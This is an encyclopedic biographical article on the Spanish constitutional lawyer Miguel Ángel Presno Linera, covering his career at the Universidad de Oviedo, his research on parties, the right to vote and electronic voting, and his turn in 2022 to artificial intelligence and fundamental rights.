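# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera: from electoral law to artificial intelligence and fundamental rights

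## Training, university posts and colleagues

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is a Spanish jurist who holds a chair in constitutional law at the Universidad de Oviedo, the public university of Asturias, in northern Spain. For most of his career he wrote about elections, political parties, citizen participation and the theory of fundamental rights. In 2022 he published an article and a short book on artificial intelligence and rights, and he has written about the subject since.

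The move is less odd than it may look. Constitutional lawyers study who may limit a person's freedom, by what kind of rule, and which court can put things right afterwards. The same questions come up when a ministry uses software to pick out benefit claimants for inspection, or when police run facial recognition in a street. Spain's Constitution of 1978 even has a clause on computers. Article 18.4 orders the legislature to limit the use of computing so as to protect honour, privacy and the full exercise of rights. From that clause the Spanish Constitutional Court derived a separate right to control one's own personal data, in STC 292/2000. (STC stands for a judgment of that court, and the figures give its number and year.)

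### Rights and organic laws

Constitutional law in Spain covers the institutions of the state and its autonomous communities, the sources of law, elections and parties, and rights. A fundamental right is one that the 1978 Constitution guarantees and that binds the legislature as well as the administration and the courts. Parliament may regulate how people exercise such a right, but Article 53 requires it to respect the right's "essential content", and the Constitutional Court can annul a statute that doesn't.

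The Constitution also requires a special kind of statute, the organic law, to develop these rights. An ordinary law passes with more votes for than against, but an organic law needs an absolute majority of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house (176 of its 350 members), in a final vote on the whole text. Article 81 also requires an organic law for the general electoral system, so two of Presno Linera's main subjects, voting and rights, fall under the same type of statute.

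Spanish rights lawyers distinguish two dimensions of each right. In its subjective dimension, a right is a claim that a person can assert. For example, someone whose telephone the police tapped without a warrant can go to court. In its objective dimension, it is a norm that obliges public authorities to shape law and policy to protect the right, whether or not anyone has complained. Parliament therefore has to write proper rules on wiretapping before any case arises.

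### From the thesis to the chair

Presno Linera began his academic career at Oviedo, attached to the research that Francisco Bastida led there on freedom of information, sovereignty, democracy and parties. This account comes from *Dos maestros del Derecho Político y Constitucional español* (Varela, Punset and Bastida, 2014), a history of political and constitutional law at Oviedo by three of the people who built the present group. His doctoral thesis is very likely *La distorsión del concepto de representación y la conversión del partido político*, which is held in the university's repository. It has the same subject as his 2000 book on political parties. The full title refers to the party's conversion into "sovereign" in the Spanish constitutional order.

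The thesis starts from the observation that modern democracies keep some institutions of liberal origin that have no place for parties. Under the free mandate, for example, nobody may legally bind a deputy's vote, yet parliamentary groups vote as blocs. As a result, it argues, the law under-regulates parties, both as associations with an outsized public role and as the agents in which political representation concentrates after elections. Parties meanwhile use both liberal and democratic institutions for their own ends, until "party democracy" comes to mean a democracy that the parties own. Until recently this had happened only in practice, and the thesis examines the next stage, in which the practice becomes law.

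The group's history does not give the date of his law degree, his supervisor's name or the year of his doctorate. The thesis's library number, 1999-101, does not establish that year.

By 2001 he was publishing in the Italian constitutional history journal *Giornale di storia costituzionale*, and in 2003 the legal publisher Aranzadi brought out his *Código Electoral*. The title page of *Innovación educativa en Derecho constitucional* (2010), which he edited with Lorenzo Cotino Hueso of the Universitat de València, gives both editors' rank as *profesor titular*, the tenured civil-service grade just below the chair. The title page of their second book, *La enseñanza del Derecho constitucional ante el proceso de Bolonia* (2011), adds that Presno Linera was already accredited for a chair.

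A *catedrático* is a full professor who holds a chair at a Spanish public university, the highest rank of the teaching civil service. Under the rules of those years, becoming one took two steps. The first was accreditation, in which a national agency reviewed a candidate's research and teaching and certified their fitness for the rank, but did not give them a post. A university then had to call a public competition for a particular chair, after which a selection committee proposed a candidate and the rector made the appointment.

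The University of Oviedo called the competition for Presno Linera's chair on 28 May 2019. The committee proposed him on 12 September and the rector, Santiago García Granda, signed the appointment four days later, according to the BOE's *Resolución de 16 de septiembre de 2019, de la Universidad de Oviedo* (2019). The BOE (*Boletín Oficial del Estado*), Spain's official gazette, published the notice on 4 October. He then had twenty days to take up the post formally, and the appointment took effect only when he did so. The chair is in constitutional law, within the Department of Public Law.

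At least eight years passed between his accreditation and his chair. His colleague Ignacio Villaverde won a chair at Oviedo by the same procedure in 2011, in a competition that the university called on 26 July and the committee decided on 28 October (BOE, 2011). A university can open a chair only when it has the money and the permission, and Spanish governments held down public hiring for much of the 2010s, so the gap is poor evidence of either man's merits.

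### The group that Ignacio de Otto founded

The Oviedo group dates from 1978, the year of the Constitution. Ignacio de Otto, then 33, came from the Universitat de Barcelona with Ramón Punset, Francisco Bastida and Joaquín Varela. They could move together because Oviedo had a vacant chair and several other open posts in *Derecho Político* (political law), as Spanish universities still called the subject.

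That subject had a distinguished past in the city. Adolfo Posada, who won the Oviedo chair in 1883 at the age of 23 and left for Madrid in 1904, had made it an encyclopedic study of state theory, sociology and foreign constitutions. Varela, who wrote the pages on Posada, points out that legal questions were secondary in it. In 1935, Posada's treatise still gave only a few pages to the Spanish constitution then in force, although its drafters had meant it to be supreme law. The newcomers of 1978 wanted a legal discipline that worked from the constitution in force.

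De Otto supplied the reasons. He was a legal adviser at the Constitutional Court from 1980 to 1984, while it was laying down its basic doctrine, and published his main work, *Derecho Constitucional. Sistema de fuentes*, in 1987. He argued that when a court can strike down the statutes of an elected parliament, the standard it applies is crucial, so scholars must fix the meaning of constitutional norms in advance, as precisely as they can. If judges rely instead on values or on a "true" constitution behind the text, he thought, they make decisions that belong to the voters' representatives, and their rulings become unpredictable. He concluded that parliament has no duty to carry out a programme hidden in the constitution, and that a law is valid as long as it does not contradict the text.

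Punset, who wrote the pages on De Otto, concedes that the "material" conceptions of the constitution that De Otto attacked are still more widespread among Spanish public lawyers than De Otto's own view. He also thinks De Otto worried too much about ordinary judges, who in practice deferred to statutes and followed the Constitutional Court's interpretations. In his opinion, De Otto's warning should now go mainly to the Constitutional Court itself.

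De Otto died in May 1988, a few days before his 43rd birthday. The other three obtained chairs and took on younger scholars. Villaverde, Paloma Requejo, Presno Linera and Benito Aláez followed Bastida's lines of research, while others joined Varela in constitutional history or Punset in parliamentary law and state theory. Bastida wrote this part of the history himself, so his praise of the group's work deserves less weight, but he was well placed to know who worked on what.

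As of 2014 the members shared one collective line of research, the general theory of fundamental rights, which covers what all such rights have in common, including who holds them, whom they bind, what they cover, which powers they give and how the law protects them. That work led to a joint book in 2004. Each member also had individual subjects. Presno Linera worked on participatory democracy, electoral law and immigration, while Villaverde worked on media, privacy and data protection, the topics closest to artificial intelligence. In 2014, Villaverde would probably have seemed the most likely member of the group to write a book on AI.

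Bastida also claims that the group shares a method, which he calls normativist and traces to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Lawyers of this school treat law as a system of valid norms and keep it apart from politics and morals. The thesis on parties fits this description quite well, because it takes a standard topic of political science, party power, and examines how it affects legal norms.

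The group also set up Derecons, an online network of constitutional lawyers, and started the electronic journal *Historia Constitucional* and the biennial series *Fundamentos*. It ran a programme of studies on the protection of rights with the ombudswoman of Asturias, and created a master's degree on the legal protection of vulnerable people and groups. Presno Linera himself wrote the introduction to a 2013 volume of proceedings on how ombudsmen protect human rights. In 2019 he and Ángel Espiniella, another Oviedo professor, published a book with the Universidad de Oviedo on forty years of struggle for the right of asylum.

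### Co-authors and doctoral students

Outside Asturias, his most visible ties are with Italy. The Universidad de Oviedo's research portal lists a 2010 volume on the leading judgments of the Italian Constitutional Court, on which he collaborated with the Italian constitutional lawyer Alessandro Pizzorusso. The university also lists a similar 2007 volume on the European Court of Human Rights as joint work with Luis Javier Mieres. In the *Giornale di storia costituzionale*, he wrote about the first 25 years of Spain's Constitutional Court (2006) and gave a Spanish lawyer's impressions of the Italian Constitution after sixty years (2008).

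In 2014 he published a book with Cesare Pinelli, a public lawyer from Rome, on the crisis of representation and new ways of taking part in politics. According to the portal of the Universidad de Oviedo, the publisher was the Fundación Coloquio Jurídico Europeo, whose board and activities the Oviedo group had joined. A year later he published a study with Carlos Ortega Santiago on the temporary replacement of elected representatives. He also wrote for non-specialists, publishing a book on the television series *The West Wing* in 2016.

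The pandemic led Presno Linera to write about emergency law and public health. The journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional* regularly sends a questionnaire to several constitutional lawyers and prints their answers side by side. He and Raúl Canosa Usera both took part in its 2021 survey on emergency law, which runs to 85 pages according to the Universidad de Oviedo. In 2022, the year of his first publications on artificial intelligence, he and Javier García Amez published a book on protecting public health against contagion. Its subtitle, as listed by the university, refers to prevention, coercion and liability.

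His work with Cotino Hueso began with teaching. On 17 June 2009 constitutional lawyers met at the Centro de Estudios Políticos y Constitucionales (CEPC), a state research centre in Madrid, to discuss how the Bologna process, the European reform of university degrees, would affect their courses. The resulting book reprinted a manifesto that called for taking law degrees out of the process, along with a reply and a rejoinder. For the second volume, in 2011, Presno Linera introduced the papers on teaching methods and wrote a chapter with his Oviedo colleague Leonardo Álvarez on "maintenance" and "innovative" learning. A ministry project on freedom of information in social networks partly funded both books.

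Presno Linera's best-documented success as a supervisor is Patricia García Majado. Her thesis examines the immunities of power, the immunity of the legal system and its pathologies. It received a special mention in the 2020 round of the national prize for theses in constitutional law, according to CEPC's *Premio Nicolás Pérez-Serrano para tesis doctorales en Derecho Constitucional*. The only other Oviedo thesis in the centre's list of awards from 1982 to 2023 is Varela's, which De Otto supervised and which won in 1982.

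Canosa Usera sat on the 2020 jury and Aláez on the next. In 2021 the jury gave its special mention to Adrián Palma Ortigosa of Valencia for a thesis on automated decisions and the use of AI systems under data protection law. Cotino Hueso supervised the thesis.

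## Earlier research on elections, participation and rights

Presno Linera's thesis described parties that had taken over the institutions meant to represent voters. In much of his later work on elections, he looks at the same relationship from the voter's side, asking what rights the Constitution gives voters and what parliament must do so that people can use them.

Stricter regulation of parties seems the natural remedy, but party politicians would have to vote for it, and a majority could use it to weaken its rivals. Article 6 of the Constitution protects the freedom to create and run parties but also requires them to be internally democratic.

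He found a smaller case of the same imbalance in the rules on opinion polls. Spanish law bans publishing them in the last days of a campaign. *Premisas para la introducción del voto electrónico en la legislación electoral española* (Presno Linera, 2016) points out that parties can still commission polls in those days and adjust their messages to the results, while voters never see the figures. He would repeal the ban, arguing that polls do no harm if they can't sway an election, and that if they can, it is hard to justify hiding them from voters. His argument overlooks bogus polls published too late to be rebutted. The Consejo de Estado, the government's highest advisory body, also favoured lifting the ban in 2009, but wanted minimum quality standards for polls, which would partly address that problem.

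### The general theory of 2004

Presno Linera worked out what a voter can demand by using a scheme he had helped to write. It comes from *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales en la Constitución española de 1978*, which he published in 2004 with Bastida, Villaverde, Requejo, Aláez and Ignacio Fernández Sarasola. In *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, Presno Linera (2022) credited that book with everything his article contained on the general theory.

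The Oviedo group's theory defines a right as fundamental by its legal rank, whereas many people would call it fundamental because it protects something human beings can't do without. Bastida Freijedo (2005), in *El fundamento de los derechos fundamentales*, separates grounds outside the law from those inside it, and describes the drafters of a constitution as selecting certain expectations and turning them into fundamental rights. A court can apply this test without first settling a moral argument. But the test also means that a claim the drafters left out isn't fundamental, however much it matters, and anyone who thinks rights exist before constitutions will find this account unsatisfying.

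For each right, the scheme then covers who holds it and whom it binds. In Spanish law, people hold fundamental rights from birth to death, so neither a foetus nor a dead person has them (STC 53/1985 and STC 231/1988), although the law may protect both in other ways. Fundamental rights mainly bind public authorities, but in some cases they also bind private parties, such as an employer in dealings with staff.

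The object is the part of life that the right protects, as the Constitution defines it in the abstract. The content is the legal powers that a holder gets to defend or use what the object covers. The guarantees protect the right and include the organic law, the duty to respect the essential content, and access to the courts.

The whole scheme uses both dimensions. The German Constitutional Court gave the classic statement of the idea in its 1958 *Lüth* judgment, which held that rights also influence every area of law. Spain's Constitutional Court followed it in STC 25/1981.

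In 2018 parliament amended the electoral law to let parties collect data on people's political opinions, provided that there were "adequate safeguards", but didn't specify them. The Constitutional Court annulled the provision in STC 76/2019. The ruling illustrates the objective dimension, because nobody had to prove that a party had misused their data. Parliament had breached the Constitution by leaving the safeguards out.

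The idea that rights oblige parliament to act fits awkwardly with De Otto's rejection of hidden constitutional programmes, because it lets lawyers find such a programme in any right. Presno Linera addresses this problem by looking for duties in the constitution's text. Article 9.2, for example, requires public authorities to facilitate participation in political life, and Article 68 requires the state to make voting easier for Spaniards abroad. His case for a duty is stronger when he can cite a clause like these than when he relies only on the general idea of radiation.

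### The right to vote as a worked example

*El derecho de voto como derecho fundamental* (Presno Linera, 2012) applies the scheme to the right to vote, starting with its object, which it defines as the political self-determination of the individuals who live under a legal system. A ballot falls within this object if it calls on the people to exercise political power, directly or through representatives, and is open to them simply because they are subject to the laws, whatever their job or social position.

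Elections for a university rector fail both tests, since people vote in them as members of the university. Workplace elections fail too. In STC 189/1993, the Constitutional Court considered a collective agreement that counted the hours staff spent electing workers' representatives as absence, which could cost them an attendance bonus. The court held that the constitutional right to vote did not cover these elections. Founding a party or launching a citizens' bill is political, but people who do so are exercising other rights.

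For Presno Linera, the right to vote consists of the power to demand that public authorities organise the vote and give legal effect to its result. He insists on legal effect because people vote to turn their will into the will of the state, and a right that ended once the ballot was cast would not achieve that.

The hardest element of the right to vote is who holds it. Presno Linera argues that anyone subject to the laws should have a say in them, and concludes that foreigners, police officers, soldiers and prisoners should all be able to vote. On prisoners, he relies on a 2002 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a comparison with minors. The court reasoned that a legislature that excludes minors is responding to a situation every citizen is in at that age, while one that excludes prisoners is deciding that some citizens are morally unworthy of voting, which the Canadian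 Charter had already ruled out.

The argument about foreigners conflicts with the text of the Spanish Constitution. Article 13.2, quoted in full in a set of Universidad de Oviedo (2010) course slides, reserves the political rights of Article 23 to Spaniards, except that a treaty or statute may open municipal elections to foreigners on the basis of reciprocity. Presno Linera says that interpretation must start from the text and that interpreters may not project their own views onto it. By that standard, his case for letting foreigners vote in Spanish general elections is a reason to amend the Constitution, but a judge could not use it to grant them the vote.

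Parliament matters most among those bound by the right to vote, because nobody can vote until a statute has set up electoral rolls, constituencies and polling stations. But Presno Linera argues that if parliament neglects this duty, the constitutional norm still applies directly, at least in its minimum content. He gives two Latin American examples. In 2003 Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the electoral authority to provide ballots in Braille, so that blind people could vote without a companion. In 2002 Argentina's Supreme Court gave the authorities six months to let detainees who had not been convicted vote.

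In Presno Linera's account, the strongest guarantee of the right to vote is to put it beyond the reach of constitutional amendment, as the German and Portuguese constitutions do but Spain's does not. Spanish voters have the organic law and can ultimately take a complaint to the Constitutional Court. He has kept up his interest in the theory of suffrage, editing a new edition of Posada's *El sufragio* (2023) with Fernández Sarasola.

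The 2007 collection of European human rights judgments, with Mieres, reflects Presno Linera's habit of arguing from foreign and international rulings. His 2012 article cites *Aziz v. Cyprus* (2004), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that states have wide freedom to design their elections but may not exclude particular groups from them. His 2019 book on asylum concerns people whose rights can't rest on citizenship, while his writing on emergency law and contagion deals with how far the state may limit or suspend rights.

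### Absent representatives and the crisis of representation

Voters can also lose representation after an election, because a deputy who has a baby or falls seriously ill may be unable to attend for months. Article 79.3 of the Constitution makes the vote of deputies and senators personal and bars them from delegating it. Unless the chamber finds an exception, the member must resign or the voters lose that member's vote. A minister for equality told the Congreso de los Diputados that her department had commissioned a legal opinion from the Universidad de Granada on maternity and paternity leave for elected officials.

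In *La sustitución temporal de los representantes políticos*, Presno Linera and Ortega Santiago (2015) examined temporary replacement, a remedy in which someone else takes a representative's seat and later gives it back. Specialists in parliamentary law cite a 2009 text by the two for the view that chambers may, and should, make exceptional arrangements for members who can't perform their duties.

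Spanish parliaments mostly took a different approach and let absent members delegate their votes, but the Constitutional Court has since made that harder. Ortea García (2023) explains in *La delegación de voto en los Parlamentos autonómicos* that disputes in the Catalan parliament led to STC 65/2022 and related judgments, which extended the requirements of Article 79.3 to regional assemblies. In the subtitle, Ortea García asks whether this will end delegated voting there.

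Replacement avoids the difficulty because a substitute casts their own vote. But the obvious substitute is the next name on the party's list, and a party that can bring in a replacement has a new way to press an awkward member to step aside. Any such scheme would need to leave the decision with the absent member, or it would increase the party control that Presno Linera criticised in his thesis.

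The 2014 volume with Pinelli covered both the crisis of representation and new channels of participation, and in 2016 Presno Linera set out his reservations about these channels. He argues that frequent online votes favour citizens with free time and good access to technology, who then count twice, once through their representative and again through their own participation. He also agrees with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that democracy depends on public argument before a decision. A long series of electronic votes can increase the number of people deciding without improving the discussion. He still defends these tools, provided that they serve real participation.

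### Electronic voting

The 2016 article applies the theory to electronic voting. Presno Linera uses the term for casting a vote on a device, either a machine at the polling station or a computer elsewhere, and not for counting paper votes by computer. Under the subjective dimension, any such system must keep the vote universal, free, secret, equal, direct and personal. The objective dimension adds what he calls an "optimisation mandate", under which public authorities should introduce electronic voting as far as they can where it would make it easier for people to exercise the right.

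Universality means that people must be able to vote without special computer skills. Presno Linera's model is Brazil, where the work began in 1986 and voting machines were in use nationwide by the municipal elections of 2000. The screen shows each candidate's photograph, number and party emblem, so people who can't read can vote unaided. The machine is light and can run on a battery without mains power, which matters in places that officials reach by helicopter or after sixteen hours in a boat. Paper ballots had in practice excluded many citizens in these conditions, and he concludes that the Brazilian state had a duty to introduce the machines.

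He reaches a different conclusion about Spain. Paper ballots and polling stations in more than 8,000 municipalities exclude almost nobody there, so the right to vote neither requires nor forbids voting machines. The exception is blind voters, who until 2007 needed another person's help to vote and so couldn't vote in secret. A reform then gave them a voting kit with instructions in Braille, but it didn't apply to local elections.

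Presno Linera worries most about Spaniards abroad, whom voting machines at polling stations would not help. Almost 1.9 million of them could vote in the general election of December 2015, about 26% more than in 2011. Parliament had changed the rules for them in January 2011, a reform he also examined in *La reforma del derecho de voto en España*. To prevent fraud, including votes in the name of the dead, the new rules required them to apply for their ballot papers at each election. The papers then had to travel through foreign postal services within a short campaign. The number who voted fell by 27% between 2008 and 2011. He sees remote electronic voting as a reasonable alternative for them.

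Remote voting makes freedom and secrecy harder to protect. Presno Linera doubts that someone voting on a home computer is more exposed to threats than someone filling in a postal vote at the same table. He takes hacking more seriously, since an intruder could read, change or block a vote. The United States government abandoned SERVE, an internet voting project for soldiers and citizens overseas, after experts found many security flaws. He replies that people can tamper with postal votes too, and that eight out of ten Spanish income tax returns in 2015 were filed online.

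The tax comparison is weak. The tax agency knows who filed each return, and taxpayers can check what it received and correct any mistake. An election authority must separate the vote from the voter, which makes an error much harder to trace. A single flaw in the software could also affect every vote cast through it, while someone who steals postal votes has to get hold of the envelopes.

Presno Linera's model for remote voting is Estonia, where voters identify themselves online with an electronic identity card and two PINs. Anyone who later votes in person cancels their online vote. This helps people who voted under pressure at home, but it doesn't protect against a server fault. Online voting grew from 9,287 people in the 2005 local elections to 31% of voters in the 2014 European elections.

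Presno Linera argues that equality requires a voting system that is simple and optional, so that a digital divide doesn't become a political one. The vote must also remain personal, so the system has to establish who is voting. Parties standing in the election should have access to the source code, with experts to help them read it, and the electoral authority should develop the software or closely supervise its development. He also wants some form of paper record that officials can recount.

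Presno Linera applies the theory strictly, even to spoiled ballots. A voting machine can prevent voters from spoiling their ballots, and he thinks parliament may allow this because a spoiled vote doesn't help to form any political decision. He says that spoiling a ballot may express personal or ideological freedom, but that this is a different right. Voters who spoil their ballots in protest might reply that they are also sending the state a message, and that the polling station is the only place where the state has to count it.

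The new rules would require a statute, and he argues that regional parliaments can adopt them for their own elections. The Basque parliament did so in 1998, but seventeen years later nobody had used the system. In Asturias, three parties proposed electronic voting in 2013, mainly for absent residents, but the regional parliament declined to consider the bill.

He concludes that Spain doesn't need electronic voting for all voters. Ordinary citizens already count the paper votes quickly and in public, and he thinks the process would lose some of its legitimacy if technicians took over. He would accept the gradual introduction of electronic voting for people whom the existing methods serve badly, such as blind voters, residents abroad and crews at sea. This is more cautious than the "optimisation mandate" he starts from, which would seem to oblige the state to help these groups. The difference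 is due to reliability, because a system that can't guarantee secrecy doesn't improve anyone's exercise of the right to vote.

Pelayo González-Torre (2025), in *Electronic Voting and Democracy*, reaches much the same conclusion and would use the technology only to fix particular problems with in-person voting. But he gives more weight than Presno Linera to the public character of the procedure. Presno Linera treats citizens' ability to watch the count as a social and political advantage of paper. If that ability is a constitutional requirement in its own right, electronic voting must pass a harder test than the one Presno Linera set.

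### Blockchain and local democracy

In 2022 he and García Majado, his former doctoral student, wrote the chapter on local democracy in a collection by Aguado i Cudolà, Berning Prieto and colleagues, *Blockchain y Gobiernos locales*. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers approve each new entry by agreed rules, so no central authority has to keep the record, and old entries are difficult to alter unnoticed. Supporters hope that a vote or petition stored this way would be safe from tampering by the officials who run the process.

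The two authors discuss participation before the technology. They argue that Article 9.2 requires local councils to facilitate participation. They contrast participatory democracy with an "inactive" kind, in which citizens only choose who will govern. Someone who takes part in a local process should be able to see the relevant public information, start a proposal, contribute to it and get an answer. The law already lets residents propose local regulations, but in a municipality of up to 5,000 people a proposal needs the signatures of 20% of them.

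García Majado and Presno Linera also draw on research by Patricia García-Espín and Manuel Jiménez Sánchez into why such processes succeed or fail. Good ones can bring together groups that would otherwise never have met. But people drop out when taking part takes too much effort or produces no results, and officials can use a consultation to win over critics or reward friends. García Majado and Presno Linera conclude that councils should design the process to avoid these dangers before they choose any electronic tool. A tamper-resistant record could show that nobody had altered the residents' proposals, but a council could still fail to act on them.

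Later that year, in the article that took him into artificial intelligence, Presno Linera wrote more bluntly that electronic voting had not raised wide expectations except in Estonia, and that blockchain voting had raised even fewer. Neither seemed likely to produce much better participation than the existing methods, although postal voting plainly needed fixing. He gives no turnout figures to support this, but Estonia's growing share of online votes doesn't refute him, because voters who switch from paper to a computer don't raise turnout. While he was writing, the Congress of Deputies was debating a more modest reform that would let Spaniards abroad download their ballot papers from the internet. Parliament passed the reform that autumn, which also ended the requirement that they apply to vote.

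## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

In the acknowledgements of *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (Presno Linera, 2022), Presno Linera traces the book to a conversation with José Tudela Aranda at an academic event in the Monasterio de Piedra, a former monastery in the province of Zaragoza. Tudela was secretary general of the Fundación Manuel Giménez Abad, which had organised the event. Presno Linera doesn't date the conversation or say which of them brought up artificial intelligence.

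Tudela wrote mostly about parliaments and how Spain divides power between the state and its regions. But he also directed the series in which the book came out, so he could offer Presno Linera a place in it. The story most likely describes an invitation from Tudela, although Presno Linera doesn't call it one. Tudela had some interest in AI himself. He and Presno Linera were among the seven people who answered a questionnaire on AI and fundamental rights, as were Aba Catoira, Balaguer Callejón and Lorenzo Cotino Hueso.

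### The foundation and its series

Manuel Giménez Abad was a legal adviser to the Cortes de Aragón, the regional parliament, and later a senator and the leader of the Partido Popular in Aragon. The Basque terrorist group ETA murdered him on 6 May 2001. A few months later Tudela, his friend and fellow adviser, suggested to Giménez Abad's son that they create a centre for legal and political studies within the parliament, according to *Vida y obra de José Tudela Aranda (1962-2026)* (García-Escudero Márquez, 2026). The Cortes, the town council of Jaca and two savings banks set up the centre on 18 April 2002. The speaker of the Cortes and Giménez Abad's son preside over it jointly, and every parliamentary group has a seat on the board.

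Tudela ran the foundation from its creation until his sudden death on 7 February 2026, at 63. The obituary *In memoriam* (2026), by the editorial board of the *Revista Española de Derecho Constitucional*, describes the foundation as dependent on the Cortes but autonomous in its work.

The foundation's statutes give it two subjects, parliament and the system of autonomous communities, and AI belongs to neither. But the foundation interprets them broadly, as covering anything that affects constitutional democracy, and is especially interested in how democracy adapts to "the new social model", so a book on AI is easy to justify. Presno Linera repeats the foundation's description of its scope almost word for word when he thanks it.

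The foundation publishes the series *Debates Constitucionales* with the law publisher Marcial Pons. Tudela directed the series, and Josep Maria Castellà and Fernando Reviriego coordinated it. Presno Linera thanks Reviriego warmly. The volumes cover current disputes, and their authors may take sides. Álvarez Rodríguez (2018) reviewed three volumes from 2017 in *Colección «Debates Constitucionales»*. In one, Itziar Gómez Fernández argued for amending the Constitution from a gender perspective. In the others, Carlos Vidal Prado wrote about the right to education and its public funding, and Rafael Bustos Gisbert proposed eight reforms to improve Spanish democracy, beginning with the electoral system and the parties. A 2021 volume covered the pandemic's effects on European economic law.

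Bustos Gisbert's subjects were close to Presno Linera's, so another book on parties or voting would also have suited the series. The series explains the book's format and publisher, but not why he chose AI.

### Dating the conversation

The foundation holds a yearly seminar called "Debates sobre el Estado" with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German body close to the Christian Democrats. Hernández (2021) reported on the tenth edition, held at the Monasterio de Piedra on 4 and 5 October 2021, in *Informe de conferencia*. Its theme was contemporary reforms of the rule of law.

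October 2021 would fit well, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act less than six months earlier and the Spanish government had finished its Digital Rights Charter in July. But the organisers used the monastery more than once, so the venue alone can't establish the year. Fundación Manuel Giménez Abad's *Debates sobre el Estado (XII)* (2023), the programme for the twelfth edition, lists it again for October 2023, which is too late for the book. Presno Linera names neither the seminar nor its theme, so October 2021 is a guess based on timing.

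In a footnote to his 2022 article, Presno Linera writes that he will continue the study in a book to be published by Marcial Pons and the foundation. He had therefore agreed to write the book, or at least expected to, before the article went to press that summer.

### Whether he had written on AI before

He doesn't appear to have published on AI in 2020 or 2021. His known work from 2021 is on emergency law. When he cites his own writing on technology in the article, he refers to his 2016 study of electronic voting and the 2022 chapter on blockchain. He calls the article "a first approach" to the effect of AI on the general theory of fundamental rights, so he could have written earlier on a narrower question. He may also have raised the subject on the blog that he lists beside his name.

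Other Spanish constitutional lawyers had written about AI before him, and he cites them. J. F. Sánchez Barrilao discussed AI as a constitutional subject in 2016, and Francisco Balaguer Callejón published on the "constitution of the algorithm" in 2021. Mario Hernández Ramos let him use an unpublished 2021 text on AI from the standpoint of constitutional law.

Presno Linera explains at the start of the article that he wrote it because lawyers were producing more and more studies of how AI affects particular rights, but had paid much less attention to how it affects the general theory of rights. He also wanted to offer legal answers and not merely ethical ones. These reasons explain his choice of angle, but apart from the conversation with Tudela, he doesn't explain why a specialist in elections turned to AI at all.

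His earlier work on electoral law may have led him to AI. In 2018, the organic law on data protection and digital rights added a clause to the electoral law that let parties collect data on people's political opinions. The Constitutional Court annulled the clause in STC 76/2019. By then, anyone who studied Spanish electoral law closely had to deal with political profiling. Presno Linera discusses the judgment in the article, but he doesn't say that it led him to AI.

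### The people who helped him

Presno Linera writes that whatever is useful in the book would have been impossible without his conversations over coffee with Roger Campione, who teaches philosophy of law at Oviedo. In 2020 Campione had published *La plausibilidad del Derecho en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, a book about law in the age of AI. Presno Linera cites it in the article on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human abilities with technology.

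Campione also wrote the introduction to the special issue of the *Revista Jurídica de Asturias* in which the article appeared. *Inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (Campione, 2022) begins with Blake Lemoine, the Google employee who had just announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Campione thinks the case raises a real philosophical question about the Turing test, under which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. Lemoine's critics accepted that LaMDA could pass for a child of seven or eight but denied that it was a person. Campione suggests that if they are right, the test may no longer be the way to decide whether a machine thinks.

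However, he considers other problems more pressing for lawyers, such as who is responsible for an authority's decision when that decision relies on an algorithm. He argues that lawyers would serve the rule of law badly if they proposed statutes on technologies they didn't understand, and that they need to work with engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians.

Presno Linera thanks two specialists for "generous help" at different times, but doesn't say what they helped with. Susana Irene Díaz Rodríguez holds a chair in computer science and artificial intelligence at Oviedo and headed its computing department. Fernando Miró Llinares holds a chair in criminal law and criminology at the Universidad Miguel Hernández in Elche and directed its Crímina research centre. Going by their fields, Díaz Rodríguez probably advised him on how the technology works, and Miró Llinares on its use by police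 and courts, which the book discusses in a long section.

Two Oviedo lecturers, Regina Fonseca in criminal law and Patricia García Majado in constitutional law, read the text and suggested changes. García Majado also wrote the blockchain chapter with him. Ignacio Villaverde, the group's specialist in data protection, isn't among the people he thanks.

### The European and Spanish texts

Meanwhile, European institutions were moving from general statements about AI towards binding rules. On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published its White Paper on artificial intelligence, a non-binding document setting out policy options. In it, the Commission predicted better medical diagnosis, more efficient farming and greater security, and listed opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use among the risks. Presno Linera quotes that passage on the third page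 of his article and infers that the Commission regards the change AI brings as inevitable.

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted two resolutions that he uses heavily. In both, the Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation; the resolutions were not law themselves. In one, it called for a legal framework on the ethics of AI and robotics. Among other things, it wanted public authorities to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying high-risk systems to support decisions about citizens. In the other, on civil liability, it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

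The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, which gave lawyers a draft with articles to interpret. Presno Linera takes his definition of an AI system from Article 3 and discusses the proposed ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places, along with its exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and certain criminal suspects. On 6 October 2021, the Parliament passed another resolution, on the use of AI by police and courts in criminal cases.

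Spain's Digital Rights Charter dates from 14 July 2021. Its drafters stated that it had no legal force and wasn't meant to create new fundamental rights. Presno Linera contrasts it with Portugal's charter of digital rights, enacted as a statute on 17 May, under which people must be told about algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them and must be able to appeal. He insisted that Spain's parliament still had to turn such aims into legal rules, including rules on transparent algorithms, police use of AI and a national supervisory authority.

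The latest text he uses is the Parliament's resolution of 3 May 2022 on AI in the digital age. He quotes it on regulation, bias, health care, children, schooling and "neurorights", proposed rights to protect the brain from outside interference.

He never says that any of these documents made him take up the subject, though they clearly gave him much of his material. The White Paper had been out for more than two years when he finished the article, and other constitutional lawyers had responded sooner. If the legislation alone had drawn him in, he could have started in 2020. The delay fits better with his own account, in which a particular person and series gave him the occasion to write. By then there was a draft law to work on.

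### From the article to the book

The article takes up 29 pages of the journal's issue 45. Presno Linera checked its online sources on 21 April 2022, a year to the day after the AI Act proposal, and kept working on the text after that, since he quotes the resolution of 3 May. The issue closed later still, because Campione's introduction cites a newspaper article of 29 June. The book followed the same year, according to its title page.

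Its first chapter, called "between science and fiction", is about eight pages long and covers the development of AI since the mid-twentieth century. Two quotations precede it, one from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on whether the computer HAL has real emotions, and the other from Isaac Asimov, whose "zeroth law" forbids robots to harm humanity.

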